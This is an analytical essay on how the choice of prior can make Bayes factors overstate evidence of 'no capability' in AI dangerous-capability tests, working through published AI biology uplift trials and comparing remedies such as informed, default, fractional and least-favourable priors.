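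A second experiment shows that a prior can become vague through a change of units. The researchers tested whether the AI was less effective when people's friends and family shared their belief. Participants rated how much they did on a slider from 0 to 100. The prior for the change in the AI's effect was normal with a standard deviation of 20. When the researchers measured that change per standard deviation of the slider ratings (27.4 points), BF10 was 0.15, or about 7 to 1 in favour of no change. When they measured it per slider point, BF10 was 0.005, or 200 to 1. The data and the number 20 stayed the same, but a change of 20 belief points per slider point would add up to 2,000 across the whole slider, on a belief scale that stops at 100.

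## What would a Bayes factor say about published uplift trials?

The two biology uplift trials mentioned earlier appeared in February 2026. The laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, while the computer-based trial found a large one. Neither group of researchers calculated a Bayes factor, so the ones below are calculated from the published results. They show how much a vague prior could have changed each conclusion.

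### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety classifiers.

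The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a protocol, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. The virus they tried to make was harmless. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures.

The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

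Hong and colleagues also fitted Bayesian models after seeing the results. Their preferred model pools all five tasks in the trial and allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. In this model, AI multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by an estimated 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability that the effect was positive. They describe the priors as "weakly informative" without giving their widths, although the analysis code is public. The widths probably made little difference to the result, because the researchers were estimating an effect.

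### Nine completions and four priors

For a Bayes factor, it is convenient to measure uplift by the log odds ratio, the natural logarithm of one group's odds of success divided by the other's. Here it is

ln[(4/73) / (5/71)] = −0.25,

with a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71) = 0.69. The estimate is only 0.36 standard errors from zero. The corresponding 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.20 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the odds of success by four-fifths or tripling them.

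The null is a log odds ratio of exactly zero, and the alternative has a normal prior centred on zero. The formula derived earlier for average scores then gives:

| Prior width | Odds ratios that get 95% of the prior's weight | BF01 | BF01 if the prior allows only positive uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1/325,000,000 to 325,000,000 | 14 | 19 |
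| 100 | 10^−85 to 10^85 | 135 | 189 |

(Nine completions are few for a normal approximation, but calculations from the exact counts give almost the same figures at widths of 1 and 10.)

With either of the sensible priors, the trial barely distinguishes uplift from no uplift. An evaluator who started at even odds would end with a 63% probability of no uplift using a width of 1, and 99% using a width of 100. Nearly all of the confidence at a width of 100 arises because the alternative predicts absurdly large effects, such as AI multiplying the odds by a billion, and almost any evidence would favour no uplift over that.

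A flat prior on each group's success rate looks more innocent. Jeffreys's test of 1935 compares one shared rate with two independent ones. If the rate is shared, every total from 0 to 153 completions is equally likely, and nine completers split 4 to 5 between the groups with probability 0.251. If the rates are independent, every pair of counts has probability 1/(78 × 77). The Bayes factor is therefore

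BF01 = (78 × 77 / 154) × 0.251 = 9.8,

just short of "strong" evidence of no uplift. This is the same test that Dablander and colleagues found to exaggerate support for "no difference" when success is rare.

The Bayes factor hardly depends on which group did better. Active Site warns in its summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main outcome. If two more people with AI had completed the sequence, their group would have been ahead by six to five, but BF01 would have risen slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8 at a prior width of 1 and from 14 to 15 at a width of 10. The estimate would have been 0.29 standard errors above zero instead of 0.36 below it, so the null would have fit slightly better. The estimate would also have been a little more precise, which increases the penalty on the wide prior.

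The trial's other results show the same thing:

| Prior width | BF01, pooled estimate for the core tasks | BF01, cell culture alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 24 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 237 | 67 |

The pooled column treats Hong and colleagues' interval as a normal likelihood for the logarithm of the ratio of success rates, centred on 0.24 with a standard error of 0.31. This is rough, because their interval already includes the influence of their own prior. Still, it produces an odd comparison. The pooled estimate leans towards uplift and the raw count leans away from it, yet with a width of 10 the pooled estimate gives *more* support for no uplift, 24 against 14. The pooled estimate is more than twice as precise, which more than doubles the penalty for width. (If the prior allows only positive effects, the pooled figure falls to 15, below the 19 for the raw count.)

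Cell culture was the task on which AI seemed to help most. About 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). With a prior width of 1, the Bayes factor slightly favours uplift. It starts to favour no uplift at a width of about 1.3, and at a width of 10 it gives moderate evidence against uplift. A developer could therefore present the trial's most worrying result as reassuring by choosing a wider prior.

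Hong and colleagues' analysis of partial progress is harder to dismiss. They divided the four main tasks into 22 monitored steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with AI than without it had reached the step. For each task, they put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%. These are estimates rather than Bayes factors, so a wide prior doesn't penalise them in the same way. They also count the progress of the many people who never finished, whereas the main outcome treats failing at the last step the same as never beginning.

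### How large a trial would be enough?

The investigators assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it would complete the core sequence, and they chose the trial's size to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people completed it. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

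Evans's measure of bias in favour of the null is also high here. If AI doubled the odds, a trial of this size would fail to produce evidence against "no uplift" roughly 56% of the time with a prior width of 1, and 88% of the time with a width of 10.

Suppose AI gives no uplift and about 6% of people in each group succeed. With a prior width of 1, the organisers would need about 3,500 people per group to reach a BF01 of 10, even if both groups had exactly the same number of successes. With a width of 10, they would need only about 35 per group, with two successes in each. That result isn't strong evidence that AI doesn't help, but the vague prior makes it look that way.

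The second design is tempting because trials are expensive. METR, which tests AI systems, published an account by one of the trial's co-authors, who puts the cost at $1.9 million. Setting the trial up took four people more than a year of dedicated work. A trial with 7,000 people would be unaffordable at a similar cost per participant.

### Testing the forecasters' prediction

The trial does contain some evidence against a large effect, which becomes visible with a more specific alternative hypothesis. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

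Those two rates imply an odds ratio of 2.7, or a log odds ratio of 1.00. The observed −0.25 is 0.36 standard errors from zero but 1.8 from the forecast. Dividing the heights of the two normal curves at the observed value gives

BF01 = exp[((1.00 + 0.25)² − 0.25²) / (2 × 0.69²)] = 4.8.

This Bayes factor is moderate evidence for no uplift rather than the uplift that the forecasters expected. The alternative hypothesis is a single value, so the Bayes factor isn't inflated by a wide prior. Allowing for uncertainty around the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives a Bayes factor of 3.4. The pooled estimate gives a similar result, favouring no effect over the forecast ratio of success rates by 3.9 to 1.

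The result depends on whose forecast serves as the alternative:

| Source of the prediction | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' plan for the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The virologists made the worst forecasts of the success rates, but the trial provides the least evidence against their forecast of AI's effect. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in either group, but they predicted that AI would have a fairly small effect on the odds of success. Nine completions are too few to distinguish an odds ratio of 1.6 from 1.

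Taking the forecasts literally would give a much larger Bayes factor, mostly because nearly everyone had underestimated how hard the tasks were. The chance of exactly four successes among the 77 people with AI is about 2.5% if the success rate is 12% in both groups, and less than one in a million if it is 12% without AI and 27% with it. The result therefore favours the first hypothesis by about 33,000 to 1. Comparing odds ratios largely removes the error about difficulty, so 4.8 is the fairer measure of the evidence about AI.

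After the results, Parry and colleagues again surveyed 65 of the forecasters about the risk of a large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These changes aren't a Bayes factor for uplift, because an outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skills. But they suggest that informed people saw the trial as useful evidence, though not as the near-proof of no uplift that a BF01 of 135 would imply.

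### The computer-based study

The 57 novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked through eight sets of tasks, ranging from answering multiple-choice questions about virology to writing code for a laboratory robot. Time limits ran from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

Ten participants, mostly without a science background, answered questions from six of the sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task from the remaining two sets, either with AI or without.

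People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 0.277 on average, compared with 0.051 for people with only the internet. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the searching that AI could have helped with.

Overall, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose a little less than fourfold. On the log scale the estimate is 1.43 with a standard error of 0.24, or 5.8 standard errors from zero. The same four priors now give:

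| Prior width | BF10, in favour of uplift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 1 | 2,100,000 |
| 10 | 550,000 |
| 100 | 55,000 |

An evaluator who started from even odds and used the unreasonable width of 10 would still end with odds of about half a million to one for uplift. The Bayes factor would favour no uplift only if the width exceeded about 5.5 million.

These figures assume that the published standard error is right. It may be too small, because ten people produced the answers to about 200 questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. If the true standard error were twice as large, BF10 would be 13 at a width of 1 and only 3.3 at a width of 10, and at a width of 100 it would favour no uplift by 3 to 1. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions posted in full online. The finding of uplift is convincing because it appears across many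 different tasks, but "half a million to one" is not a literal measure of its certainty.

The study may also understate what AI can do. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

### Where the width of the prior matters

Increasing the prior's width from 1 to 100 multiplies the support for no uplift by about 80 in the laboratory trial and 37 in the computer-based study. This could change a decision only in the laboratory trial, where the Bayes factor is close to 1 under the narrower prior and a wide enough prior can push it past any conventional threshold. The computer-based study favours uplift by two million to one under the narrower prior, and would still favour it by about 50,000 to one under the wider prior.

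Laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities are more realistic than tests at a computer, but they are also more vulnerable to a vague prior because they produce less data. Eight weeks of laboratory work produced one yes-or-no result per person on the main outcome, and only nine of those results were yes. A novice at a computer can answer dozens of questions in the same time. Evaluators who want to know whether someone could really make a virus will therefore usually have so little data that a vague prior can overwhelm it.

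*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI uplift may be substantially greater for digital work than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the direct comparison is weaker evidence than the separate results, "half a million to one" and "no significant difference", might suggest. The two log odds ratios differ by 1.68, with a standard error of 0.73, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. With a prior width of 1 on the gap, the Bayes factor favours a real difference by 3.2 to 1. With a width of 10 the evidence is evenly balanced, and with a width of 100 it favours equal uplift by 10 to 1. The trials also used different people and different tasks, so even a real gap might not be due to the difference between digital and laboratory work.

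Both trials tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants got access to GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to the account published by METR, which proposes repeating such trials about every six months. Models have since improved on at least one of the computer-based task sets. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes the set that includes the robot task, reports that leading models now match or exceed human experts on that set. So even a precise finding of no uplift in 2025 would have been poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

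A repeat of the laboratory trial at the same size might also be inconclusive. After the forecasters learned the 2025 results, their median prediction for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of people with AI, or about five out of 77, would complete the core sequence. If five people without AI also succeeded, BF01 would be 1.8 with a prior width of 1 and 15 with a width of 10.

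## Which priors and methods reduce the sensitivity?

The most direct remedy is to use the prior to describe the dangerous systems that evaluators want to catch, rather than to express ignorance. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, treat the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the hypothesis and should change the Bayes factor too. They list theory, logic, earlier data and expert judgement as sources for a prior.

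### Informed priors

Evaluators can base the prior on the threshold rate, the lowest success rate that they would count as dangerous. Suppose this rate is 10%, and they think that a model with some ability is as likely to fall below it as above it. The Beta(1, *b*) prior with a median of 10% has *b* = 6.6. Ten failures in ten attempts then give a BF01 of 16.6/6.6 = 2.5, instead of 11 under a flat prior. To reach a BF01 of 10, the model must fail 60 times in a row, instead of nine under a flat prior. A model with a 10% success rate has a 0.2% chance of failing 60 times in a row and a 39% chance of failing nine times in a row.

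Evaluators can check the informed prior by calculating its predictions. It gives a model with some ability a 40% chance of failing ten times in a row, while the flat prior gives 9%. Evaluators who think 9% is too low for a 32-step network attack have a reason to reject the flat prior before seeing any results. Even with the informed prior, they can easily miss rarer successes, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 60 runs 55% of the time.

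Evaluators can also base a prior on an older model's results, but the Beta(1, 11) prior from a predecessor's ten failures badly underestimated a much better successor. Giving equal weight to Beta(1, 11) and the flat prior avoids this. With this mixture, ten failures give a BF01 of 3.3, and twelve successes in twelve attempts have a probability of about 1 in 26, compared with 1 in 1.4 million under Beta(1, 11) alone.

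Expert forecasts are a third source of priors. In the laboratory uplift trial, BF01 was 1.5 when the alternative hypothesis was the virologists' forecast and 4.8 when it was the median forecast of all the forecasters. That threefold difference is small compared with the 80-fold change from widening a normal prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100. But experts can make the same mistake, as most of these forecasters did when they misjudged the difficulty of the tasks.

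The prior must not come from the data under test. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) explains that a prior fitted to the same data artificially raises the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis that uses it, because the prior then overlaps more with the likelihood. In the trial with 100 novices, an analyst who centred a very narrow prior on the observed uplift of 0.25 points would get a BF10 of nearly 23, the maximum possible with those data.

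### Default priors

Many researchers instead use a standard prior of fixed width. For comparing averages, this is usually a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal curve but has much heavier tails. Half its weight lies within one "scale" of zero. Bartoš and colleagues use the customary scale of √2/2, or about 0.71 standard deviations of the individual scores.

For the 100 novices, this prior gives a BF01 of 0.44, close to the 0.46 from a normal prior with a width of 1. Doubling the scale gives 0.81. With a scale of 100 points, the Cauchy prior gives 55, which is worse than the normal prior's 44. So the protection comes from fixing the width, and the shape of the curve makes almost no difference.

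A fixed width prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one after the trial, but it is the same whether an uplift of 0.1 points would be harmless or catastrophic. The width is also set in standard deviations of the scores, so if careless grading doubled the standard deviation, the prior would become twice as wide in points. For success rates, the flat prior is itself a common default, and it lets evaluators stop after nine failures.

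### Letting some of the data set the prior

Statisticians can remove an improper prior's arbitrary height by using a small part of the data, a *training sample*, to turn the prior into a proper one. They then calculate the Bayes factor from the rest of the data. A *minimal* training sample is the smallest one that makes the prior proper. For the average uplift, with the standard deviation known, one participant is enough.

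The result then depends on which participant is the training sample. The other 99 novices give a BF01 of 0.44 if that participant scored the same with and without the model, and 3.2 if the participant gained two points. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) describes this as a new dependence that replaces the old one. James Berger and Luis Pericchi's *intrinsic* Bayes factor addresses it by averaging over all possible training samples. For the novices, the average BF10 would be about 1.6, or a BF01 of 0.63, if individual scores followed a normal curve. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) instead proposes a lower bound across training samples, which here would be a BF01 of 0.44.

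Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional* Bayes factor avoids choosing participants. It takes a fraction *b* of everyone's data by raising the whole likelihood to the power *b*, and divides each hypothesis's ordinary marginal likelihood by the one calculated from that fraction.

For the novices, the likelihood of a true average uplift *μ* is

*A* × exp(−*n*(*x̄* − *μ*)²/2*s*²),

where *x̄* is the observed average and *A* doesn't depend on *μ*. With a flat prior of height *c*, the area under this curve gives a marginal likelihood of *cAs*√(2π/*n*). Raising the likelihood to the power *b* changes that to *cA*^*b* × *s*√(2π/*bn*). Dividing one by the other cancels *c* and leaves *A*^(1 − *b*) × √*b*. The same division for the null gives *A*^(1 − *b*) × exp(−(1 − *b*)*z*²/2). Therefore

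BF01 = exp(−(1 − *b*)*z*²/2) / √*b*.

*Objective Bayes Covariate-Adjusted Sparse Graphical Model Selection* (2015) gives O'Hagan's default fraction as the size of the minimal training sample divided by *n*, which is 1/100 here. With *z* = 2.5, BF01 is 10 × exp(−3.094) = 0.45.

Analysts now choose the fraction *b* instead of the prior's width, and that choice still affects the result. In effect, the method uses a normal prior centred on the observed average, with a standard deviation of *s*/√(*bn*). This is 1 point at *b* = 1/100 and about 0.3 points at *b* = 1/10, where BF01 falls to 0.19. But analysts cannot make the prior unreasonably wide without using less than one participant's worth of data.

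Ormerod and colleagues reach almost the same answer by another route. Their "cake priors" become infinitely wide under both hypotheses, at rates chosen so that the troublesome terms cancel. For the novices this leaves a BF01 of about √*n* × exp(−*z*²/2):

| Method | BF01, average uplift of 0.25 points | BF01, average uplift of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, width 1 | 0.46 | 10 |
| Cauchy prior, default scale | 0.44 | 9.0 |
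| Fractional, *b* = 1/100 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Intrinsic, averaged | 0.63 | 14 |
| Cake prior | 0.44 | 10 |

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all five methods follow the same convention of giving the prior roughly as much information as one participant would provide. That convention is sensible when no better information is available, but it isn't evidence about how much uplift a dangerous model would give.

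These methods are harder to apply when every attempt fails. The flat prior on log-odds is improper and stays improper after any number of failures, because failures alone never rule out success rates arbitrarily close to zero. A training sample can make it proper only if it includes at least one success. A flat prior on the success rate is already proper, but the fractional method still changes the result. With ten failures and *b* = 1/10, one failure's worth of data turns the flat prior into Beta(1, 2), and the other nine give a BF01 of 5.5, half the 11 that the flat prior gives without the fractional method. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013), which compares these methods for count data, notes that in general the fractional method concentrates the prior under the rival hypothesis near the null when the data roughly agree with the null.

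Both methods use the data to choose the prior, which can favour the wrong hypothesis. *On the safe use of prior densities* reports simulations in which intrinsic Bayes factors nearly always favoured the model with the improper prior when it was true, but were more likely to favour the wrong model for some parameter values when the other model was true.

Lovric accepts that intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors deal with the Bartlett effect but points out that they do not remove the Lindley effect. Under the fractional formula, if *z* stays at 2.5 while the trial grows from 100 people to a million, BF01 rises from 0.45 to 44.

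### Adjusting the prior odds

Another approach leaves the wide prior alone and changes the prior odds to compensate. In 1993 Robert proposed giving the null a prior probability of

1 / (1 + √(2π) × *w*),

where *w* is the prior's width in standard errors. For the novices, a width of 1 point is 10 standard errors, so "no uplift" starts with a probability of 3.8%. With a width of 100 points it starts at 0.04%. BF01 still rises from 0.46 to 44, but the posterior probability of no uplift hardly moves, from 1.8% to 1.7%. That is close to the p-value of 1.2%.

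The drawback is clear when the trial finds nothing. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) gives the limiting probability of the null as 1/(1 + √(2π) × exp(*z*²/2)). Even if the observed average were exactly zero, this would be only 29%, so a developer could never show that a model is probably harmless. Evaluators who widened the prior because they didn't know the size of the effect would also have to say they were almost certain that there was one.

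Lovric recounts that Robert later called the proposal "flawed from the measure-theoretic angle". Villa and Walker objected that, in the limit, it lets data raise a probability from zero. Their alternative keeps the width finite and bases the null's prior probability on the average information lost by wrongly choosing the null, which gives 1/(1 + exp(*w*²/2)). They then choose the width that produces a given false-alarm rate. If evaluators reject the null when its posterior probability falls below 5%, and want that to happen 5% of the time when the null is true, the width is 2.11 standard errors.

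This removes the analyst's freedom to choose a width, but the null's probability starts at just under 10% and cannot rise above 20%. Villa and Walker also show that the procedure has the same form as a conventional significance test, and conclude that "Bayes makes no contribution to this problem". An evaluator who adopts it loses the ability to measure evidence for absence, which was the main reason for using a Bayes factor in a capability test.

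### Interval hypotheses

Lovric would replace the point null with a range of negligible effects. "No capability" would mean that the uplift or success rate is too small to matter, and "capability" would mean that it is larger. Evaluators must choose the boundary, but Lovric argues that this boundary has a direct practical meaning, unlike the width of a prior.

Using interval hypotheses resolves the conflict in very large samples. Suppose uplifts within 0.1 points of zero are negligible. A million novices with an average uplift of 0.0025 points would give a tiny p-value against exactly zero, but Bayesian and conventional tests of the interval would both indicate that the effect is negligible. Interval hypotheses also directly address whether an effect is large enough to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reforms, stresses that a Bayes factor favouring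 exactly zero does not by itself show that an effect is too small to matter.

The Bartlett effect survives, though. For a single prior that covers both hypotheses, BF01 is the posterior odds that the uplift is negligible divided by the prior odds. For the original 100 novices, with an average of 0.25 points, the results are:

| Prior width | Prior probability of negligible uplift | Posterior probability | BF01 |
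|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 6.9% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.80% | 6.7% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.08% | 6.7% | 89 |

An evaluator could report "strong evidence" of negligible uplift even though the same calculation gives a 93% chance that the uplift is more than negligible.

Success rates have the same problem. Take ten failures, a threshold of 10% and one flat prior split at the threshold. The prior probability that the rate is below the threshold is 10%. The posterior probability is 1 − 0.9^11, or 69%. So

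BF01 = (0.686/0.314) / (0.1/0.9) = 19.7.

This Bayes factor is higher than the 11 for a null of exactly zero, yet it leaves a 31% probability that the model is dangerous. It is large mainly because the flat prior gave safe rates so little weight. If evaluators gave each side of the threshold a 50% prior probability, the same Bayes factor would leave only a 5% probability of danger.

Other priors change both figures. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, BF01 is 4.0 and the posterior probability that the rate is below the threshold is 86%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, BF01 is 2.9 and that probability is close to 100%. A Bayes factor for an interval should therefore always come with the prior and posterior probabilities of that interval.

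Narrowing the interval doesn't help either. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) proves, for a related comparison of an interval with the full range of values, that the Bayes factor approaches the point-null result as the interval shrinks. In the ten-failure example, lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% reduces BF01 from 19.7 to 11.6, and BF01 tends to 11 as the threshold approaches zero.

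López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) show in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* how much the weights inside an interval can change the Bayes factor when there are few data. They consider political case studies in which researchers count the pieces of evidence for and against a theory. In their example, nine of twelve pieces support the theory. One hypothesis is that more than half of all the evidence that could be found supports it, and the other is that at most half does. With equal weight on every proportion within each range, the Bayes factor for the theory is 20.67. Putting more weight on proportions near one half lowers it to 7.35, and putting more on the extremes raises it to 28.08.

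### Sensitivity curves

If the conclusion depends on the prior, evaluators can show a sensitivity curve, which plots the Bayes factor against the prior's width. Readers can then see the width at which the conclusion changes and judge whether that width is believable. In the uplift trials, the conclusion changed at a believable width of 1.3 for cell culture and an absurd 5.5 million for the computer-based study.

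Computing the curve used to be slow for complicated models, because analysts had to refit the model at each width. Bartoš and colleagues put a prior on the width and recover the whole curve from one additional fit. In one example, their approach took less than a minute, compared with around 13 minutes for ten separate fits, so computing time is a poor reason to report only one width.

Their examples also show that a Bayes factor can mislead even when it is steady across prior widths. Across nine published experiments on precognition, the Bayes factor in favour of a real effect was above 100 at almost every width. When the researchers used models that allowed for publication bias, it was close to or below 1 across the whole range. The original result was probably wrong, mainly because of publication bias rather than the choice of prior. A capability test with poor elicitation could likewise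 give a Bayes factor that wrongly favours no capability under every prior.

A curve also covers only the priors its author thought to include, so it can miss disagreements like the one Dablander and colleagues found between scales.

### The least favourable prior

Evaluators can avoid choosing a range of priors by calculating the worst case over all priors. Suppose "no capability" means a success rate of zero, "capability" means any rate at or above a threshold *q*, and the model fails all *n* attempts.

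These failures have a probability of 1 under the null and (1 − *p*)^*n* at a success rate of *p*, which gets smaller as *p* increases. No rate at or above *q* can therefore give the failures a probability greater than (1 − *q*)^*n*. The marginal likelihood is an average of such probabilities, so it can't exceed that figure either, whatever the prior. Hence

BF01 ≥ 1/(1 − *q*)^*n* = (1 − *q*)^(−*n*).

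A prior with all its weight on *q* gives exactly this value, so no higher bound is possible. The guarantee can be small:

| Threshold rate | Least BF01 after 10 failures | Failures needed to guarantee a BF01 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 299 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 59 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 30% | 35 | 9 |

With a threshold of 1%, a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level also needs 299 failures. The requirements match because a guaranteed factor of 20 means that a model at the threshold has at most a 1/20 chance of failing every time. The Bayesian calculation loses its apparent advantage over the significance test, but that advantage came from giving weight to success rates that were easy to rule out.

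The same reasoning works when there are some successes. With a floor rate of 2% and one success in 20 attempts, a flat prior gave a BF01 of 5.7. Against a threshold of 10%, the least favourable prior gives 1.01, which is practically no evidence. In the laboratory uplift trial, the lowest BF01 is about 2.4 across all priors under which AI at least doubles the odds of success. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't depend on the width of the prior.

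The bound covers only the rates on the capability side. Rates between zero and the threshold belong to neither hypothesis, so a large BF01 doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Evaluators also can't usefully take the worst case on both sides. López and colleagues keep equal weights for the theory they favour and choose the worst case only for its rival, which reduces their Bayes factor from 20.67 to 2.73. If they also chose the worst weights for the favoured theory, the Bayes factor would be near zero whenever there was any evidence against that theory.

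### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as protection systems for nuclear plants, often have some prior knowledge but not enough to justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them state only what they can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The method then uses whichever of the priors fitting that statement gives the least confidence in the system.

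*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer, and before road testing an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. How many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

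The least favourable prior puts 90% of the weight exactly on the company's target, the worst rate that would still count as success, and the other 10% on a rate just worse than that of human drivers. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A conventional analysis requires 275 million miles.

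In a capability test, the dangerous event is the model's success, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose evaluators are 50% confident, based on the model's training and its predecessors, that its success rate is at most 0.1%. After ten failed attempts, their worst-case confidence that the rate is below 10% is 74%. Their worst-case confidence that it is below 1% is only 52%, barely above the 50% they started with. To reach 95% confidence, they would need 29 failures in a row for the 10% threshold and 326 for the 1% threshold.

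Conservative inference treats ignorance in the opposite way from a vague prior, because an evaluator who can defend less about their prior beliefs gets weaker support. An evaluator who can defend no prior belief at all gets a worst-case confidence of zero, however many attempts fail. This gives a developer who wants to show that a model is safe a better incentive, because they need to collect more evidence to get a stronger conclusion.

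The developer must still justify the initial belief, because the result depends heavily on it. If the initial confidence were 20% instead of 50%, ten failures would leave only 42% confidence that the rate is below 10%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal interviews in which experts review independent tests and comparable systems, then say how surprised they would be by various successes and failures. If experts' answers differ, assessors should repeat the calculation across the range. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than the initial belief. If evaluators have stated a belief only about rates below 0.1%, no number of failures will justify confidence in a rate below 0.01%.

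A prior that is cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) emphasises that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence. The flat prior on a success rate has the same fault, because it is cautious for estimating the rate but lenient for testing a hypothesis about it.

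The worst case also assumes that the attempts are independent. In Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, when assessors doubt this, their worst-case confidence at first rises with each error-free run but eventually falls towards zero, because a long clean record can also come from unusually favourable conditions that persist from one run to the next. In a capability test, a broken tool or a badly written prompt could make every attempt fail in the same way. Evaluators might then learn little more from three hundred failures than from one, and they would learn more by changing the set-up than by running it again.

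## How should a pass-or-fail rule use the evidence?

A Bayes factor measures evidence, but a no-capability verdict is a decision that also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Evaluators can miss a real ability and release a dangerous model without safeguards, or they can raise a false alarm and put safeguards on a harmless one.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Evaluators who give a no-capability verdict risk a miss, so their expected cost is *M* × P(capability | data). If they withhold the verdict, their expected cost is *F* × P(no capability | data). The verdict is the cheaper choice when

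P(no capability | data) / P(capability | data) > *M*/*F*.

The left side is the posterior odds of no capability, which equal BF01 times the prior odds. The verdict therefore requires

BF01 > (*M*/*F*) / prior odds.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to deploy a model. In its example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. With equal prior odds, BF01 must exceed 100 to justify deployment. That threshold drops to about 11 for an evaluator who already thinks "no capability" nine times as likely as "capability", and rises to 900 for one who thinks the reverse.

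Suppose a model fails all of its 100 attempts at a task, the cost ratio is 100, and the null is a success rate of zero. With equal prior odds, the verdict depends on what "capability" means:

| Success rate under "capability" | BF01 for 0 of 100 | No-capability verdict? | Failures in a row needed for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 101 | Yes, just | 100 |
| Beta(1, 6.6), with a median of 10% | 16 | No | about 650 |
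| Exactly 10% | 38,000 | Yes | 44 |
| Exactly 1% | 2.7 | No | 459 |

Giving a missed capability much more weight than a false alarm doesn't correct for a vague prior. With a flat prior, the rule still clears the model after 100 failures, although these are only weak evidence against a 1% success rate.

The rule also treats missing a 1% success rate and missing a 90% one as equally bad. That is reasonable if attackers can keep trying, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. If each attempt is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught, a 1% rate is much less dangerous, and evaluators could set a higher threshold rate.

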